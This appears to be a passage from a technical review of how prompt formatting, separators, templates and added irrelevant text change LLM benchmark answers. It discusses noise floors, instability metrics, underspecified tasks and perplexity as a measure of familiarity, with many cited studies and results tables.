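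Rane also found that storing some of the model's intermediate numbers at lower precision turned 63 wrong answers right and 61 right answers wrong. Accuracy hardly changed, but the flip rate was 3.4%, about twice what reordering produced. So a change can have a real effect even when the flips balance and average accuracy stays nearly the same.

The noise floor is uncertain. Rane compared three restarts of the same setup in pairs, and the number of flipped questions ranged from 25 to 62 depending on the pair. A noise floor estimated from one pair can therefore make an unchanged system look changed, as happened in one of Rane's checks.

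*Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) separates prediction noise, which comes from a model giving different answers to the same question, from data noise, which comes from the choice of questions. Averaging over runs reduces prediction noise but not data noise. Comparing results question by question reduces data noise, because a hard question is usually hard in both conditions. On HumanEval, a programming benchmark with 164 problems, Wang estimates that two models at around 50% accuracy must differ by 11 points for a simple comparison to be significant. Pairing the questions and averaging over runs lowers this to between 2 and 4 points. Comparisons between formats can use the same method, since the questions don't change.

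### Instability above the noise floor

In *The Illusion of Robustness*, Zhang, Koyejo and Yang (2026) used repeated runs to measure answer flips on individual questions and compare them with a noise floor. They put meaningless text, made of random strings such as "grfogdm" and "qzdk", in front of the question rather than changing its format.

They made ten such texts of 10,000 tokens each and tested eight models on up to 500 questions from each of four benchmarks: MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU; Humanity's Last Exam, which contains expert questions from many fields; GPQA Diamond; and SimpleQA Verified, which asks for short facts. The models ran with reasoning turned off or at its lowest setting. Each model answered every question 20 times without the added text and 20 times with it, twice for each of the ten texts. A separate model graded the final answer in each reply, so odd phrasing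 should rarely count as a flip.

Let $s_{i0}$ be the probability that the model answers question $i$ correctly without added text, and $s_{ij}$ the probability with text $j$. The average change on that question, over $M$ texts, is

$$\Delta_i = \frac{1}{M} \sum_{j=1}^{M} s_{ij} - s_{i0}.$$

The average of $\Delta_i$ over all questions is the ordinary change in accuracy, in which gains and losses cancel. Instability ignores the direction of each change:

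$$\text{INS} = \frac{1}{N} \sum_{i=1}^{N} |\Delta_i|.$$

Worst-tail degradation looks only at the harm. Sort the changes from the largest loss to the largest gain, take the worst 10% of questions, $m$ in number, and average their losses:

$$\text{WTD} = -\frac{1}{m} \sum_{\ell=1}^{m} \Delta_{(\ell)}.$$

If each of the 20 questions that flipped in the colon-and-dash example (ten each way) went from always right to always wrong or the reverse, the change in accuracy would be 0, instability would be 20% and worst-tail degradation would be 100%. Instability can still miss effects on a question when one text helps and another hurts, because the two effects cancel inside $\Delta_i$.

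Both measures are above zero even when the added text has no effect. If a model gets a question right half the time, two sets of 20 answers to it will typically differ by about 13 points by chance, and taking absolute values stops chance gains and losses from cancelling out. Worst-tail degradation is biased further because it selects the questions with the worst results, including those whose scores fell most by chance.

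Zhang and colleagues estimated this bias with a bootstrap, a method that simulates new experiments by drawing repeatedly from existing data. For each question, they used only the answers given without added text. They drew 20 of these at random, with repeats allowed, to stand in for the baseline, and another ten pairs to stand in for the ten texts. Both groups came from the same answers, so any difference between them was due to chance. They computed both measures, repeated the procedure 1,000 times, and used the average as the noise floor.

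The table gives the MMLU-Pro results for five of the models, in percentage points, with the noise floor in brackets.

| Model | Change in accuracy | Instability (floor) | Worst-tail degradation (floor) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | +0.3 | 4.6 (2.2) | 20.6 (10.6) |
| GPT-5.4 | −2.1 | 6.7 (2.1) | 36.8 (10.6) |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.0 | 6.5 (2.2) | 30.7 (11.0) |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | +2.3 | 7.5 (1.6) | 25.8 (8.2) |
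| Mistral Large 3 | −3.6 | 10.2 (1.8) | 56.5 (9.2) |

About half of GPT-5.5's apparent instability is noise. Its accuracy changed by at most 0.9 points on each of the four benchmarks, and it was the most consistently stable of the models that ran without reasoning. GPT-4.1 is the clearest example of gains on some questions offsetting losses on others. Its overall accuracy didn't change, but on its worst tenth of questions it lost about 20 points beyond the noise floor. Mistral Large 3 was much less stable. On GPQA, its accuracy fell by only 3 points overall, but by 53 points beyond the noise floor on its worst tenth of questions.

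Subtracting an average floor is a rough correction, so Zhang and colleagues also split the runs in two. They used one half to pick the worst questions and the other half to measure the loss on them, so that chance failures in the first half could not inflate the measured loss. On MMLU-Pro, the loss was 12 points for GPT-5.5 and 52 for Mistral Large 3, close to the 10 and 47 points found by subtracting the floor.

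The errors suggest that the added text changed how the models worked out their answers. For the MMLU-Pro questions on which GPT-5.4 got much worse, a model classified 62% of the mistakes as calculation errors. One question required calculating 22 / 2 + 9. GPT-5.4 began its reply with the wrong answer, 19, both with and without the added text. Without the text, it then reached 20 in its explanation and switched to the correct option, but with the text, it wrote that 11 + 9 = 19. Zhang and colleagues found that letting the models reason for longer reduced the instability but did not remove it.

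### Which questions flip

Different models did not tend to flip on the same questions, as they should have if some questions were simply fragile. The average correlation between two models' changes was 0.00 on both MMLU-Pro and SimpleQA. Noise can hide a correlation, so Zhang and colleagues checked how well each model's changes matched across two halves of its own runs. On MMLU-Pro the average correlation between halves was 0.73, high enough that a true correlation of 0.30 between models would still have shown up as at least 0.22. The flips are therefore repeatable, but they differ from model to model.

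Ambiguity in the questions did not predict the flips either. Three models judged whether each question was clear, and the number that called it ambiguous or incomplete was unrelated to how much GPT-5.4's accuracy on it changed. Accuracy tended to change more on questions that GPT-5.4 sometimes got right and sometimes got wrong without the added text, with a correlation of 0.21 when this uncertainty and the change in accuracy were measured in separate runs. The uncertainty did not predict whether accuracy would rise or fall.

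These results may not transfer to formatting, because they come from adding irrelevant text. Ten thousand tokens of nonsense push the question far from the start of the prompt and give the model material it might try to interpret, while a new separator does neither. Ten tokens of nonsense are a closer comparison, and they also produced some instability, but for GPT-5.4 the changes had a correlation of only 0.08 with those from 10,000 tokens. Knowing which questions one disturbance affects may therefore not help predict the effect of another. The method is safer to apply to formatting. An evaluator could replace the ten texts with ten formats and keep the repeated runs, the formulas and the bootstrap.

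The link between flips and uncertainty may also carry over to formatting changes, because it appears under other disturbances. *One Bias Score, Two Factors* (2026) reports that when evaluators reorder the options, flips concentrate on questions where the model's top two options have similar probabilities. In a typical case, a question whose answer flipped had a smaller gap than one whose answer stayed the same in 85% of comparisons. In Rane's experiment, small gaps between the leading tokens also went with flips, although reply length predicted flips almost as well. When a model gives two answers nearly equal probability, a small change can flip its choice, so the flip is weak evidence about what the model reliably knows.

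But near-ties can't explain everything. In the split-run check on GPQA, Mistral Large 3's accuracy on its worst tenth of questions fell by 62 points, so the model must have been getting those questions right at least 62% of the time, on average, without the added text.

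## Prompts that leave the task unclear

Some formatting effects remain after better scoring and repeated runs, and one possible cause is that the prompt doesn't make the task clear. For example, a prompt might be a film review followed by "Answer:". Its writer may want a sentiment label, "positive" or "negative", but a summary or more of the review could also fit. The model produces a next token even when the task is unclear, and a detail such as the punctuation after "Answer" may affect which kind of text it produces.

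This idea has a simple mathematical form. Let $x$ be the content of the prompt, $f$ its format, $t$ a possible task and $y$ a reply. Then

$$p(y \mid x, f) = \sum_t p(t \mid x, f)\; p(y \mid x, t).$$

The first factor is the weight that the model in effect gives to task $t$, and the second is the probability of the reply if $t$ is the task. *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference* (Xie, Raghunathan and colleagues, 2021) uses a formula of this kind to explain how models pick up a task from examples in the prompt. The format appears only in the first factor, so the formula implies that the format makes no further difference once the task is settled. If a model handles an odd separator badly even when it has the right task, the formula is wrong, and the rest of the format's effect needs a different explanation.

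Here are some illustrative numbers for a favourable review. In the summary column, "negative" has a small probability because a summary might open with "Negative points aside".

| | Label the sentiment | Summarise | Continue the review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability that "positive" comes next | 0.90 | 0.01 | 0 |
| Probability that "negative" comes next | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0 |
| Weight of the task with a colon | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.50 |
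| Weight of the task with a dash | 0.01 | 0.49 | 0.50 |

With the colon, "positive" has a probability of 0.20 × 0.90 + 0.30 × 0.01 = 0.183 and "negative" has 0.035. With the dash, "positive" has 0.014 and "negative" has 0.026. Log-likelihood scoring therefore counts the colon answer as right and the dash answer as wrong, although the model is equally good at labelling sentiment with both formats. If adding the question "Is this review positive or negative?" puts all the weight on labelling, "positive" has a probability of 0.90 with either format.

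If the explanation is right, naming the task should make accuracy vary less between prompts. It should also raise the total probability of the permitted labels, which is only 0.04 with the dash.

### Minimal prompts and instructions

Pecher, Spiegel and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Prompt Sensitivity in Large Language Models for Text Classification*, tested both predictions on SST2 (the sentiment of film reviews), AG News (the topics of news articles) and MMLU. The six models were the base and instruction-tuned versions of LLaMA-2-13B, LLaMA-3.1-8B and LLaMA-3.2-3B. For each dataset, they wrote or collected ten minimal prompts, such as a review followed by "All in all, the film was", and ten instruction prompts, which state the task and list the permitted labels. The prompts in each set differ in wording as well as layout, so the experiment is only indirect evidence about formatting.

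Instructions helped most clearly with the base version of LLaMA-3.1-8B on MMLU. When Pecher and colleagues compared the probabilities of the four option letters, instruction prompts raised average accuracy from 43.6% to 57.0% and cut the standard deviation between prompts from 14.4 points to 0.6. On SST2, the same model's accuracy rose from 69.2% to 85.4%, and the deviation fell from 7.3 points to 4.3. Instructions made a larger difference when the model wrote its reply. They raised the share of SST2 replies that contained the right label and no other from 4.1% to 72.7%, because with minimal prompts the model tended to write more about the film.

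On AG News, instructions instead lowered the accuracy of all three base models, in LLaMA-2-13B's case from 60.5% to 49.4%. LLaMA-3.2-3B also did worse with instructions on SST2, where its deviation rose from 5.1 points to 11.9. One possible reason for the AG News result is that the instructions described the task slightly wrongly. They used "technology" as the label for a category that also includes science, and LLaMA-3.1-8B gave that label a much lower probability than the other three labels.

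Adding two solved examples per class to the minimal prompts helped more consistently. With minimal prompts on MMLU, the instruction-tuned LLaMA-3.1-8B had a deviation of 20.7 points, larger than the base model's. The examples reduced it to 2.4 and raised accuracy from 51.2% to 66.7%. However, adding examples to the AG News instruction prompts left LLaMA-2-13B's accuracy at 49.4% and its label probabilities almost identical to four decimal places. Eight extra articles in a prompt should change the probabilities more than that, so the model may not have received the examples in this condition.

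### What the label probabilities show

The results fit the second prediction well. With minimal prompts, the base LLaMA-3.1-8B gave the four AG News labels average probabilities between 0.00005 and 0.00025, so the scorer was comparing words that the model was very unlikely to write. With instructions, the averages rose to between 0.03 and 0.11.

Label probabilities also explain most of the 14.4-point deviation on MMLU. Pecher and colleagues divided the minimal prompts into those with above-average and below-average label probabilities. The first group averaged 52.7% accuracy and the second 22.4%, which is no better than guessing. The overall average was 43.6%, so the first group must have contained seven prompts and the second three. Most of the deviation therefore comes from three prompts that failed to elicit a letter.

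A high label probability doesn't guarantee accuracy, though. Within each type of prompt, those with higher label probabilities did better, but this didn't hold between prompts of different types. On AG News, even the worse group of minimal prompts scored 65.9% with LLaMA-3.1-8B, slightly above the 65.7% of the better group of instruction prompts, whose label probabilities were thousands of times higher. Instructions apparently made it clear that the model should reply with a label, but didn't help it choose the right one.

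### An unclear task or a failure to answer

Pecher and colleagues used linear probes to find out where the two types of prompt start to differ inside the model. A linear probe is a simple classifier trained to extract a piece of information from a model's activations, the numbers that each layer passes to the next. The researchers trained a probe on each layer to predict the correct label.

In the middle layers, the probes generally did well with both types of prompt. Accuracy peaked around layer 20 and then fell towards chance in the last layers, except in LLaMA-2, where it fell much earlier. Pecher and colleagues conclude that the models can do the tasks internally and that unclear prompts cause most of their harm near the output. But for LLaMA-3.1 on MMLU, where instructions helped most, the probes were clearly more accurate with instructions even in the middle layers, so part of the gain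 probably arose before the output stage.

A late failure fits both an unclear task and the performance explanation, on which the model has the answer but something stops it from coming out. The sentiment of a review is useful for summarising or continuing it, so a model may compute the sentiment whatever it is about to write. If it is about to start another sentence of the review with "The", the last layers don't need to produce a label. The model then gives no label because it is continuing the review, not because something blocked its answer.

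The probe results can't distinguish between these accounts because the experimenters supply the task. They train each probe on examples labelled by sentiment, whereas a minimal prompt may not indicate that sentiment matters. A probe's success shows that the information is present in the model, but not that the model has identified labelling as its task.

The fall in the last layers is hard to interpret. A model calculates its output probabilities from the final activations in an essentially linear step, and LLaMA-3.1-8B labelled 85% of the reviews correctly with instruction prompts, so a linear classifier should have been able to predict the label from those activations. Pecher and colleagues don't describe the fall as limited to minimal prompts, so some of it may reflect how well the probes fitted the data.

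Each of their MMLU instruction prompts tells the model both to choose an answer and to reply with a single letter, so the gain could come from clarifying the task or from making the answer easier to extract.

### Requirements that the prompt leaves out

A prompt can name a task but leave much of it unspecified. In *What Prompts Don't Say*, Yang, Shi and colleagues (2025) studied requirements that a developer might care about but not write down, such as having a travel assistant warn about the weather. They collected 20 requirements each for explaining code, giving travel advice and describing products. Each prompt stated ten of the 20 requirements for its task, and a program or a language model checked whether the replies met each one.

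In 41.1% of cases, Llama-3.3-70B, GPT-4o and o3-mini met an unstated requirement at least 98% of the time. They did this most often with requirements about the form of the reply, such as opening with a summary, and least often with requirements that apply only in certain situations. On average, replies met a requirement 22.6% less often when the prompt left it out.

Leaving a requirement out also made the results less stable. The standard deviation between prompts was 8.9 points, more than twice that for stated requirements. When a newer version of a model replaced an older one, compliance fell by more than 20% for 5.9% of unstated requirements, almost twice the share for stated ones. The gap in standard deviation may partly be a ceiling effect, since compliance can't vary much when replies nearly always meet a requirement.

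Stating every requirement is only a partial remedy, because it reduces guessing but gives the model more to keep track of. Models met a requirement 98.7% of the time when it was the only one in the prompt, but with 19 at once the average fell to 85.0% for GPT-4o and 79.7% for Llama.

These experiments changed the content of prompts, so they show that behaviour is less stable where a prompt leaves something unspecified, but not that layout is responsible. The codebook study by Çelebi and Penczynski gives more direct evidence about layout, which affected accuracy less often when the prompt included the full codebook than when it included only one-line descriptions.

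### When solved examples settle the task

Solved examples can also show a model what its task is. *Prompt Programming for Large Language Models* (2021) points out that repeating the same operation on different inputs is a common pattern in ordinary text, so a model can recognise it in a prompt. It also warns that a model may look for a pattern that runs from one example to the next instead of treating the examples as independent.

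In the mixture formula, the format shifts the odds only once, but each example adds evidence about the task, so a few examples can outweigh the format. Suppose that labelling starts with a weight of 0.20 after a colon and 0.01 after a dash, as in the table, and that each example is ten times as probable if the task is labelling as it is otherwise. Each example then multiplies the odds in favour of labelling by ten. After three examples, the weights are 0.996 and 0.91, and after five both are at least 0.999.

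Tong, Zeng and Zhang (2026), in *Demonstrations, CoT, and Prompting*, proved a general version of this result. They assume an ideal predictor that follows the mixture formula, and a finite set of tasks that each produce distinguishable data. Take two prompts with the same $N$ examples but different instructions, $i$ and $i'$. With high probability, once $N$ is large enough,

$$|p(y \mid i) - p(y \mid i')| \le 2\beta e^{-\alpha N},$$

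where $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are positive constants. The influence of the instruction shrinks exponentially, even if the instruction is wrong. "Template" in their paper means an instruction rather than a layout, but the reasoning would also apply to a layout that shifts the odds only once.

The result doesn't hold when the wrong instruction varies from example to example. Tong and colleagues illustrated this by giving Qwen3-235B up to 50 examples of three-digit addition and measuring how strongly its output depended on the operator signs. When they replaced every plus sign with a multiplication sign but kept the sums as answers, the dependence started high and fell as they added examples. When they instead replaced each plus sign at random with a multiplication, division or subtraction sign, the dependence rose as they added examples.

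Real models only approximate the ideal predictor, so the bound on the expected difference for a trained model has a second term:

$$2\beta e^{-\alpha N} + 2\,\mathbb{E}\,|q - q^*|,$$

where $q$ is the trained model's prediction and $q^*$ the ideal one. Examples drive the first term towards zero, but they need not reduce the second. If a model remains sensitive after many clear examples, the theory attributes this to imperfect training, not to uncertainty about the task.

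A separator recurs with every example, so it could add misleading evidence about the task each time. If each example made labelling ten times as likely but each separator made it one-twentieth as likely, adding examples would make the task less clear. The underspecification explanation needs this effect, but Xie and colleagues rule it out by assuming that no separator is much more likely under one task than another.

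An unclear task might help explain a result from Su and colleagues. On Banking77, a classification task, they replaced the meaningful labels with codes such as "class_00", so the model had to learn from the examples what each label meant. Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy could be as low as 20% or as high as 80% depending on whether a space or a line break separated the examples, and it remained sensitive to the separator as they went from two examples to ten. But a separator could also make the examples harder to use even when the task is clear, so this result doesn't establish that the task was unclear to the model.

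### Prompts that are clear to people

The main objection to the underspecification explanation is that format effects persist when the task seems fully specified. Results still vary widely between formats when the prompt includes five solved examples, and LLaMA-3.2-3B's results on SST2 had a deviation of 11.9 points across instructions that all named the task and both labels. When Zhang and colleagues added meaningless text, the ambiguity of individual questions did not predict which answers flipped, though a clear question can still appear in a prompt that leaves the task unclear.

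Another difficulty is that different prompts work best for different questions. A prompt that only made the task less clear should lower accuracy on most questions. Sadrieh found instead that the interaction between wording and question accounted for more than 70% of the variability on two benchmarks. One tests whether a statement follows from a text, and the other whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. The formula can fit this result because its weights depend on the question as well as the format, but only if the same prompt leaves the task unclear on some questions and not on others.

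Defenders of the explanation can reply that a prompt may be clear to people but ambiguous to a model. *Task Ambiguity in Humans and Language Models* (Tamkin, Handa and colleagues, 2022) tested both on sentences that fit two classification rules at once. For example, "The duck is in the canyon" mentions both an animal and an outdoor location, so two labelled examples could not show which feature mattered. When an instruction named the feature, people made no mistakes on five of the six tasks, and OpenAI's two best models at the time came close. The other models did relatively poorly, including one with 175 billion parameters that hadn't been trained on human feedback.

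The same instruction made the task clear to people but apparently not to most of those models. The task may have been unclear to the weaker models, or they may have interpreted it correctly but been unable to detect the relevant feature. If every mistake counts as evidence that the model was doing a different task, no result could count against the explanation that the task was unclear, because even a model that always writes "A" could be described as correctly doing the task "write A".

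One safeguard against wrongly blaming an unclear prompt is to require evidence in the replies that the model was doing a different task. The forecasting experiment by Guo and colleagues provides such evidence, because Qwen3-4B was about to answer the quoted question instead of predicting how many readers would get it right. A wrong option letter alone is not enough.

The explanation also predicts that information about the task should help more than other added text. Su and colleagues began the prompt with a line describing what followed as multiple-choice questions with answers, separated by a given character. Average accuracy across separators rose from 49.7% to 63.9% for Qwen2.5-7B on MMLU, and from 52.2% to 77.8% for Llama-3.1-70B on CommonsenseQA. This fits the explanation, but the line identifies both the kind of text and the separator, and they didn't compare it with an irrelevant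 line of similar length. The higher averages also don't show whether accuracy varied less between separators.

The most direct safeguard would be to measure which task the model is performing without relying on whether its answer is right. Yang, Li and colleagues (2026) describe a possible measure in *Shared Lexical Task Representations Explain Behavioral Variability In LLMs*. They studied attention heads, the components that carry information between positions in the text, and translated each head's output into the words it most favoured. Given "The capital city of Japan is", some heads in Llama-3.1-8B produced words such as "cities", which describe the task rather than the answer. On average, 73% of these heads were the same whether the prompt used an instruction or examples.

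Prompts that led to wrong answers activated these heads more weakly, and sometimes activated heads for a competing task. For instance, a model asked who produces the Bluesmobile might name the film it appears in, *The Blues Brothers*, instead of Dodge. Yang, Li and colleagues corrected some of the wrong answers by replacing the heads' activations with amplified averages from successful prompts. Because these averages carried information about the task and not about a particular answer, this is causal evidence that a weak task signal can produce errors.

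The measure covers simple tasks and differences in wording or examples, not separators, and it may miss other ways a model represents its task. Davidson, Gureckis and colleagues (2025), in *Do different prompting methods yield a common task representation in language models?*, selected heads by their causal effect on answers instead of the words they promote. With this selection method, instructions and examples shared only 4 of the 20 most important heads in Llama-3.1-8B. A weak signal in one set of heads therefore doesn't prove that the model has no representation of the task. But if two formats produced equally strong task signals by both methods and the answer still flipped, uncertainty about the task would be a poor explanation.

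## Formats the model rarely saw in training

According to the unfamiliar-format explanation, a model may identify the task correctly and still do it worse in an unusual layout. The format then belongs in both factors of the formula for unclear tasks:

$$p(y \mid x, f) = \sum_t p(t \mid x, f)\; p(y \mid x, t, f).$$

If so, naming the task should help less than practice with the layout, either in training or through solved examples in the prompt.

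### How training could tie an ability to a layout

Training adjusts a model's parameters to make the actual next token in each text more probable. If exam questions in the training data nearly always have a line break before "Answer:", training strengthens whatever computation gives the right letter in that format. The same computation may also work when a dash replaces the line break, but if it doesn't, the data contain few examples that would correct it.

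Kim, Jung and colleagues (2026), in *Form Over Content In Gradient-Based Data Attribution Methods*, measured how similarly different datasets would adjust a model in training. They put the questions of five benchmarks into seven answer formats: True/False, Yes/No, four styles of option label, and JSON. For 64 examples of each combination, they calculated the adjustment that training on the example would make. They compared the directions of these adjustments using the cosine, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for unrelated ones. After a correction for noise, the cosine was near 0.4 for different benchmarks with the same type of answer format, but near 0 for the same benchmark in two different types of format, as low as for datasets with nothing in common. The pattern was the same from early pretraining through to instruction-tuned models.

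The result makes it plausible that practice in one format helps little with another, but it is less informative about small changes of layout. The four styles of option label, such as A–D and 1–4, counted as one type, and the adjustments agreed well within that type. The measure also averages over all 4,096 pairs of examples. At most 64 of these paired a question with itself in another format, so whatever the two versions share would barely affect the average.

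*Born a Transformer -- Always a Transformer?* (2025) reports that pretrained models were better at retrieving and copying to the right than to the left, although theory predicts that the architecture can learn both equally well. The proposed reason is that continuing a pattern forwards is more natural in ordinary text. This shows that pretraining can leave a model better at one direction than the other, but it is only an analogy for layout, because direction is part of the task here.

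### Perplexity as a measure of familiarity

Testing the explanation requires a measure of how familiar a prompt is. Exact matches are too rare to be useful: when Gonen, Iyer and colleagues (2022), in *Demystifying Prompts in Language Models via Perplexity Estimation*, searched the training data of a model called OPT for 108 prompts, they found only nine. They used perplexity instead, which measures how unpredictable the model finds a text. For a text $x$ of $t$ tokens,

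$$\text{PPL}(x) = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{t}\sum_{i=1}^{t} \log p(x_i \mid x_1, \dots, x_{i-1})\right).$$

Suppose a model gives the four tokens in a prompt probabilities of 1/4, 1/8, 1/2 and 1/4. Their product is 1/256, and the perplexity is the fourth root of 256, which is 4. On average, the model was as uncertain as if it had been choosing between four equally likely tokens each time.

Suppose the third token was a colon, and an odd separator with a probability of 1/512 replaces it. If the other probabilities stay the same, the perplexity rises to 16. A rare word in that position would raise it just as much, so perplexity alone doesn't show whether the format or the content is rare. In a 100-token prompt, the odd separator would raise perplexity by only about 6%, unless it also made later tokens harder to predict.

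### Whether predictable prompts work better

Gonen and colleagues proposed that a prompt works better the more often it, or something like it, appears in the training data. They therefore expected prompts with lower perplexity to do better, and were the first to test this widely on models that predict the next token. A few months earlier, Lu, Zhu and colleagues (2022), in *What Makes Pre-trained Language Models Better Zero-shot Learners?*, had proposed much the same idea for models that fill in blanks.

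For each task, Gonen and colleagues wrote a few prompts and used GPT-3 and machine translation to expand them into 94 to 178 paraphrases. They calculated each prompt's perplexity with the input but without the answer, and averaged it over 1,000 inputs. The table gives the correlation between perplexity and accuracy for the two largest models they tested. Negative correlations support the hypothesis.

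| Task | OPT-175B | Bloom-176B |
|---|---|---|
| AG News (news topics) | −0.77 | −0.44 |
| DBpedia (topics) | −0.51 | −0.35 |
| Emotion | −0.30 | −0.48 |
| Newspop (news topics) | −0.20 | −0.59 |
| CoLA (grammaticality) | −0.04 | −0.25 |
| IMDB (film reviews) | +0.14 | −0.08 |
| Tweet Offensive | +0.18 | −0.20 |

Most of the correlations have the predicted sign, but their strength varies widely. With OPT, perplexity accounts for about 59% of the variance in accuracy between prompts on AG News and 9% on Emotion. On IMDB, OPT assigned the correct label a higher probability after less predictable prompts, with a correlation of 0.35. Choosing prompts with low perplexity helps a little. The three lowest-perplexity prompts scored about 2 points higher than the hand-written ones on average, but 12.5 points lower on AG News with Bloom.

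The correlations don't show that familiarity improves results, because a more predictable prompt may also be clearer. On AG News, OPT's accuracy was 41% with "What is this piece of news regarding?" and 71% with "What is the most accurate label for this news article?" The second question makes it clearer that the answer should be a label. Each prompt listed the possible labels, which probably reduced the ambiguity but may not have removed it.

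Nearly all of these differences are in wording. Punctuation had a clear effect only in a task of translating single words, where prompts with quotation marks around the words had lower perplexity and better results. The quotation marks may have helped by making the prompts more familiar or by making the task clearer, since an opening quotation mark at the end of a prompt shows that a word comes next. Among the prompts with quotation marks, OPT's correlations between perplexity and performance ranged from −0.28 to −0.38, weaker than the −0.44 to −0.48 for all prompts together, so part of the overall correlation came from the difference between prompts with and without quotation marks.

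### Difficult questions and predictable brackets

A familiar prompt can still contain a hard question. Li, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *FAMICOM*, found that the link between perplexity and accuracy faded on tasks that need more steps of reasoning, so they combined familiarity, $f$, with complexity, $c$:

$$\text{FamiCom} = f^a \cdot c^{-b}.$$

They tested it on questions from 28 multiple-choice tasks, each preceded by solved examples from other tasks. To estimate complexity, they asked the model how many steps a question would take. Performance had a correlation of 0.43 with familiarity alone, 0.70 with complexity alone, and 0.85 with the two combined. For the combination, they set $a$ and $b$ both to 1 after a search.

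The familiarity score behind these figures measures how similar the model's representations of the 20 least predictable tokens are to one another. This is different from perplexity and has more to do with content than layout. The high combined correlation also provides little evidence about formatting, because replacing a colon with a dash doesn't change the steps a question needs. FamiCom does give a reason for caution when comparing perplexity across different questions, because difficulty can hide or imitate an effect of familiarity.

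*Sample Design Engineering* (Guo, Wang and colleagues, 2024) poses a more direct problem for perplexity. The researchers asked six models with about 7 billion parameters to judge customers' opinions of aspects such as food and price from Chinese reviews. The models had to answer in running text, on separate lines or in JSON. With two solved examples in the prompt, JSON had the lowest perplexity in every model. In one model, its perplexity was 29.0, compared with 47.7 for running text and 47.9 for separate lines.

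This gave JSON no consistent advantage. JSON did better than separate lines in three models and worse in the other three, measured by chance-corrected agreement with the correct labels. After further training on 500 examples in each format, JSON did slightly worse in five of the six models on reviews of the same kind.

JSON may have low perplexity because it is repetitive, rather than because the models had seen it often. Each judgement repeats the same brackets, quotation marks and field names, which are easy to predict after the first few. This lowers the average perplexity without making the review easier to judge. The result is therefore at least as strong evidence against using perplexity to measure familiarity as it is against the unfamiliar-format explanation.

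### Looking for more direct evidence

There is little direct evidence linking how often a model saw a format in training to its accuracy on that format. Researchers could look for it by counting question layouts in a model's training data and comparing the counts with its accuracy, or by pretraining identical models on the same content in different layouts. *Formula-One Prompting* (2026) comes closest to the first approach. It counts phrases and notation associated with different problem-solving methods, such as step-by-step language and computer code, in eight open collections of training text totaling about 81.7 trillion tokens. This shows that counting on the necessary scale is possible, but the paper doesn't count formatting features such as separators or option labels.

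The evidence is a little more direct for instructions. Sadrieh cites earlier work in which instruction-tuned models consistently did worse with valid wordings that were absent from their training. This is what we would expect if unfamiliar formats hurt performance, although the evidence concerns wording rather than layout.

One way to test unfamiliar formats is to use a newly invented notation, which models trained before its invention can't have seen. TOON is a compact alternative to JSON that replaces most brackets and quotation marks with indentation and tables. In *Token-Oriented Object Notation vs JSON*, Matveev (2026) asked 21 models to write short records in both notations. For a simple list of users, 94.8% of first attempts were correct in JSON and 90.5% in TOON. For an invoice, 90.0% were correct in JSON and 0% in TOON.

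All 210 first attempts at the invoice failed, which looks more like a systematic misunderstanding of the rules, or a mismatch with the checking software, than a slightly weaker ability. The TOON prompts also contained a long explanation of the notation that the JSON prompts didn't need. The task was to write valid TOON, so the experiment provides little evidence about whether an unfamiliar layout makes other tasks harder.

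*Notation Matters* (Kutschka and Geiger, 2026) tested reading a format separately from writing it. In one condition, five model configurations read descriptions of software tools in TOON but still wrote their requests to the tools in JSON. Averaged over four benchmarks, each configuration's accuracy was 1 to 9 points lower than when it read JSON. Some individual results changed more, in both directions. Mistral-Small-24B fell from 89% to 53% on part of one benchmark and gained 13 points on another.

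Reading TOON was not consistently harmful, which suggests that rarity alone does not cause large losses. This may be partly because TOON borrows its indentation and tables from older notations, so its parts are familiar even if the combination is new. Kutschka and Geiger also describe a larger experiment by McMillan, with 11 models and 9,649 trials, in which the choice between TOON, JSON and two other notations had no significant overall effect on writing database queries.

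### The wrong template and no template

Chat templates provide another test because developers train instruction-tuned models on particular templates. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) compared templates on two mathematical base models from the Qwen2.5 family. The Qwen template uses that family's chat markers and includes an instruction to reason step by step. The R1 template, from a different developer, presents the question as part of a conversation with an assistant who thinks before answering. The table gives average accuracy over five mathematics benchmarks.

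| Prompt | Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | Qwen2.5-Math-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Question only | 33.1% | 38.2% |
| Qwen template | 24.2% | 26.5% |
| Four solved examples | 19.7% | 23.8% |
| R1 template | 7.9% | 0.0% |

Both models did best with no template, which is odd because base models often continue a question instead of answering it. Liu and colleagues suspect that the developers pretrained the models on questions joined directly to their answers, which would make the bare question the familiar format. This explanation fits the results well, but it is a guess about the training data, inferred from the same behaviour it explains.

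The templates change more than the layout, because they also add words and instructions. On one benchmark, the larger model's accuracy fell from 69.0% with the question alone to 0.0% with the R1 template. A drop to zero suggests that none of the replies reached an answer the software could accept, rather than that the model became worse at mathematics.

Results from further training support the idea that the model already had the ability. Liu and colleagues trained the smaller model with reinforcement learning, which rewards correct final answers. With suitable practice questions, its accuracy reached about 40% under every template. With the Qwen template, training on grade-school problems alone nearly doubled its accuracy on harder ones, so the training probably brought out an existing ability. With the R1 template, the model needed a broader set of questions, so it may have learned something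 new.

A model's own chat template can also lower its accuracy. In *Programs-of-Layers in LLMs through the Lens of Cortical Areas* (2026), adding the template reduced accuracy on 200 mathematics questions for all six models tested, usually by a lot. The prompt's content, including one solved example, stayed the same. Instruction-tuned models saw their templates in later training, so a simple version of the unfamiliar-format explanation predicts that adding them would help. The explanation could still hold if worked problems in plain text were more common in pretraining, but it predicts very little if either kind of training can be chosen as the relevant one after the results are known.

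### Why models prefer different formats

Different training data could explain why the best format differs so much between models. *Models Know Models Best* (2026) reports that visible features of a question don't reliably predict whether a model will do better with option letters or with a cloze form. It attributes a model's better results with one form partly to the formats that model saw in training. Guo, Wang and colleagues suggest a similar explanation for the three chat models in their study, two of which did well with JSON after further training while the third did not. Neither study compares these results with a record of the models' training data.

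There are two reasons to doubt that training data explain most of the disagreement. Developers usually train the different sizes of a model family on much the same data, yet LLaMA-2-7B and LLaMA-2-13B agreed on the better of two formats only slightly more often than chance. In experiments by Gonen and colleagues, an average of 7.1 of the ten most predictable prompts (those with the lowest perplexity) were the same for OPT and Bloom, compared with 3.1 of the ten most accurate. Measurement error probably lowers the second figure, but familiarity, as measured by perplexity, can't account for much of the difference in which prompts worked best for the two models.

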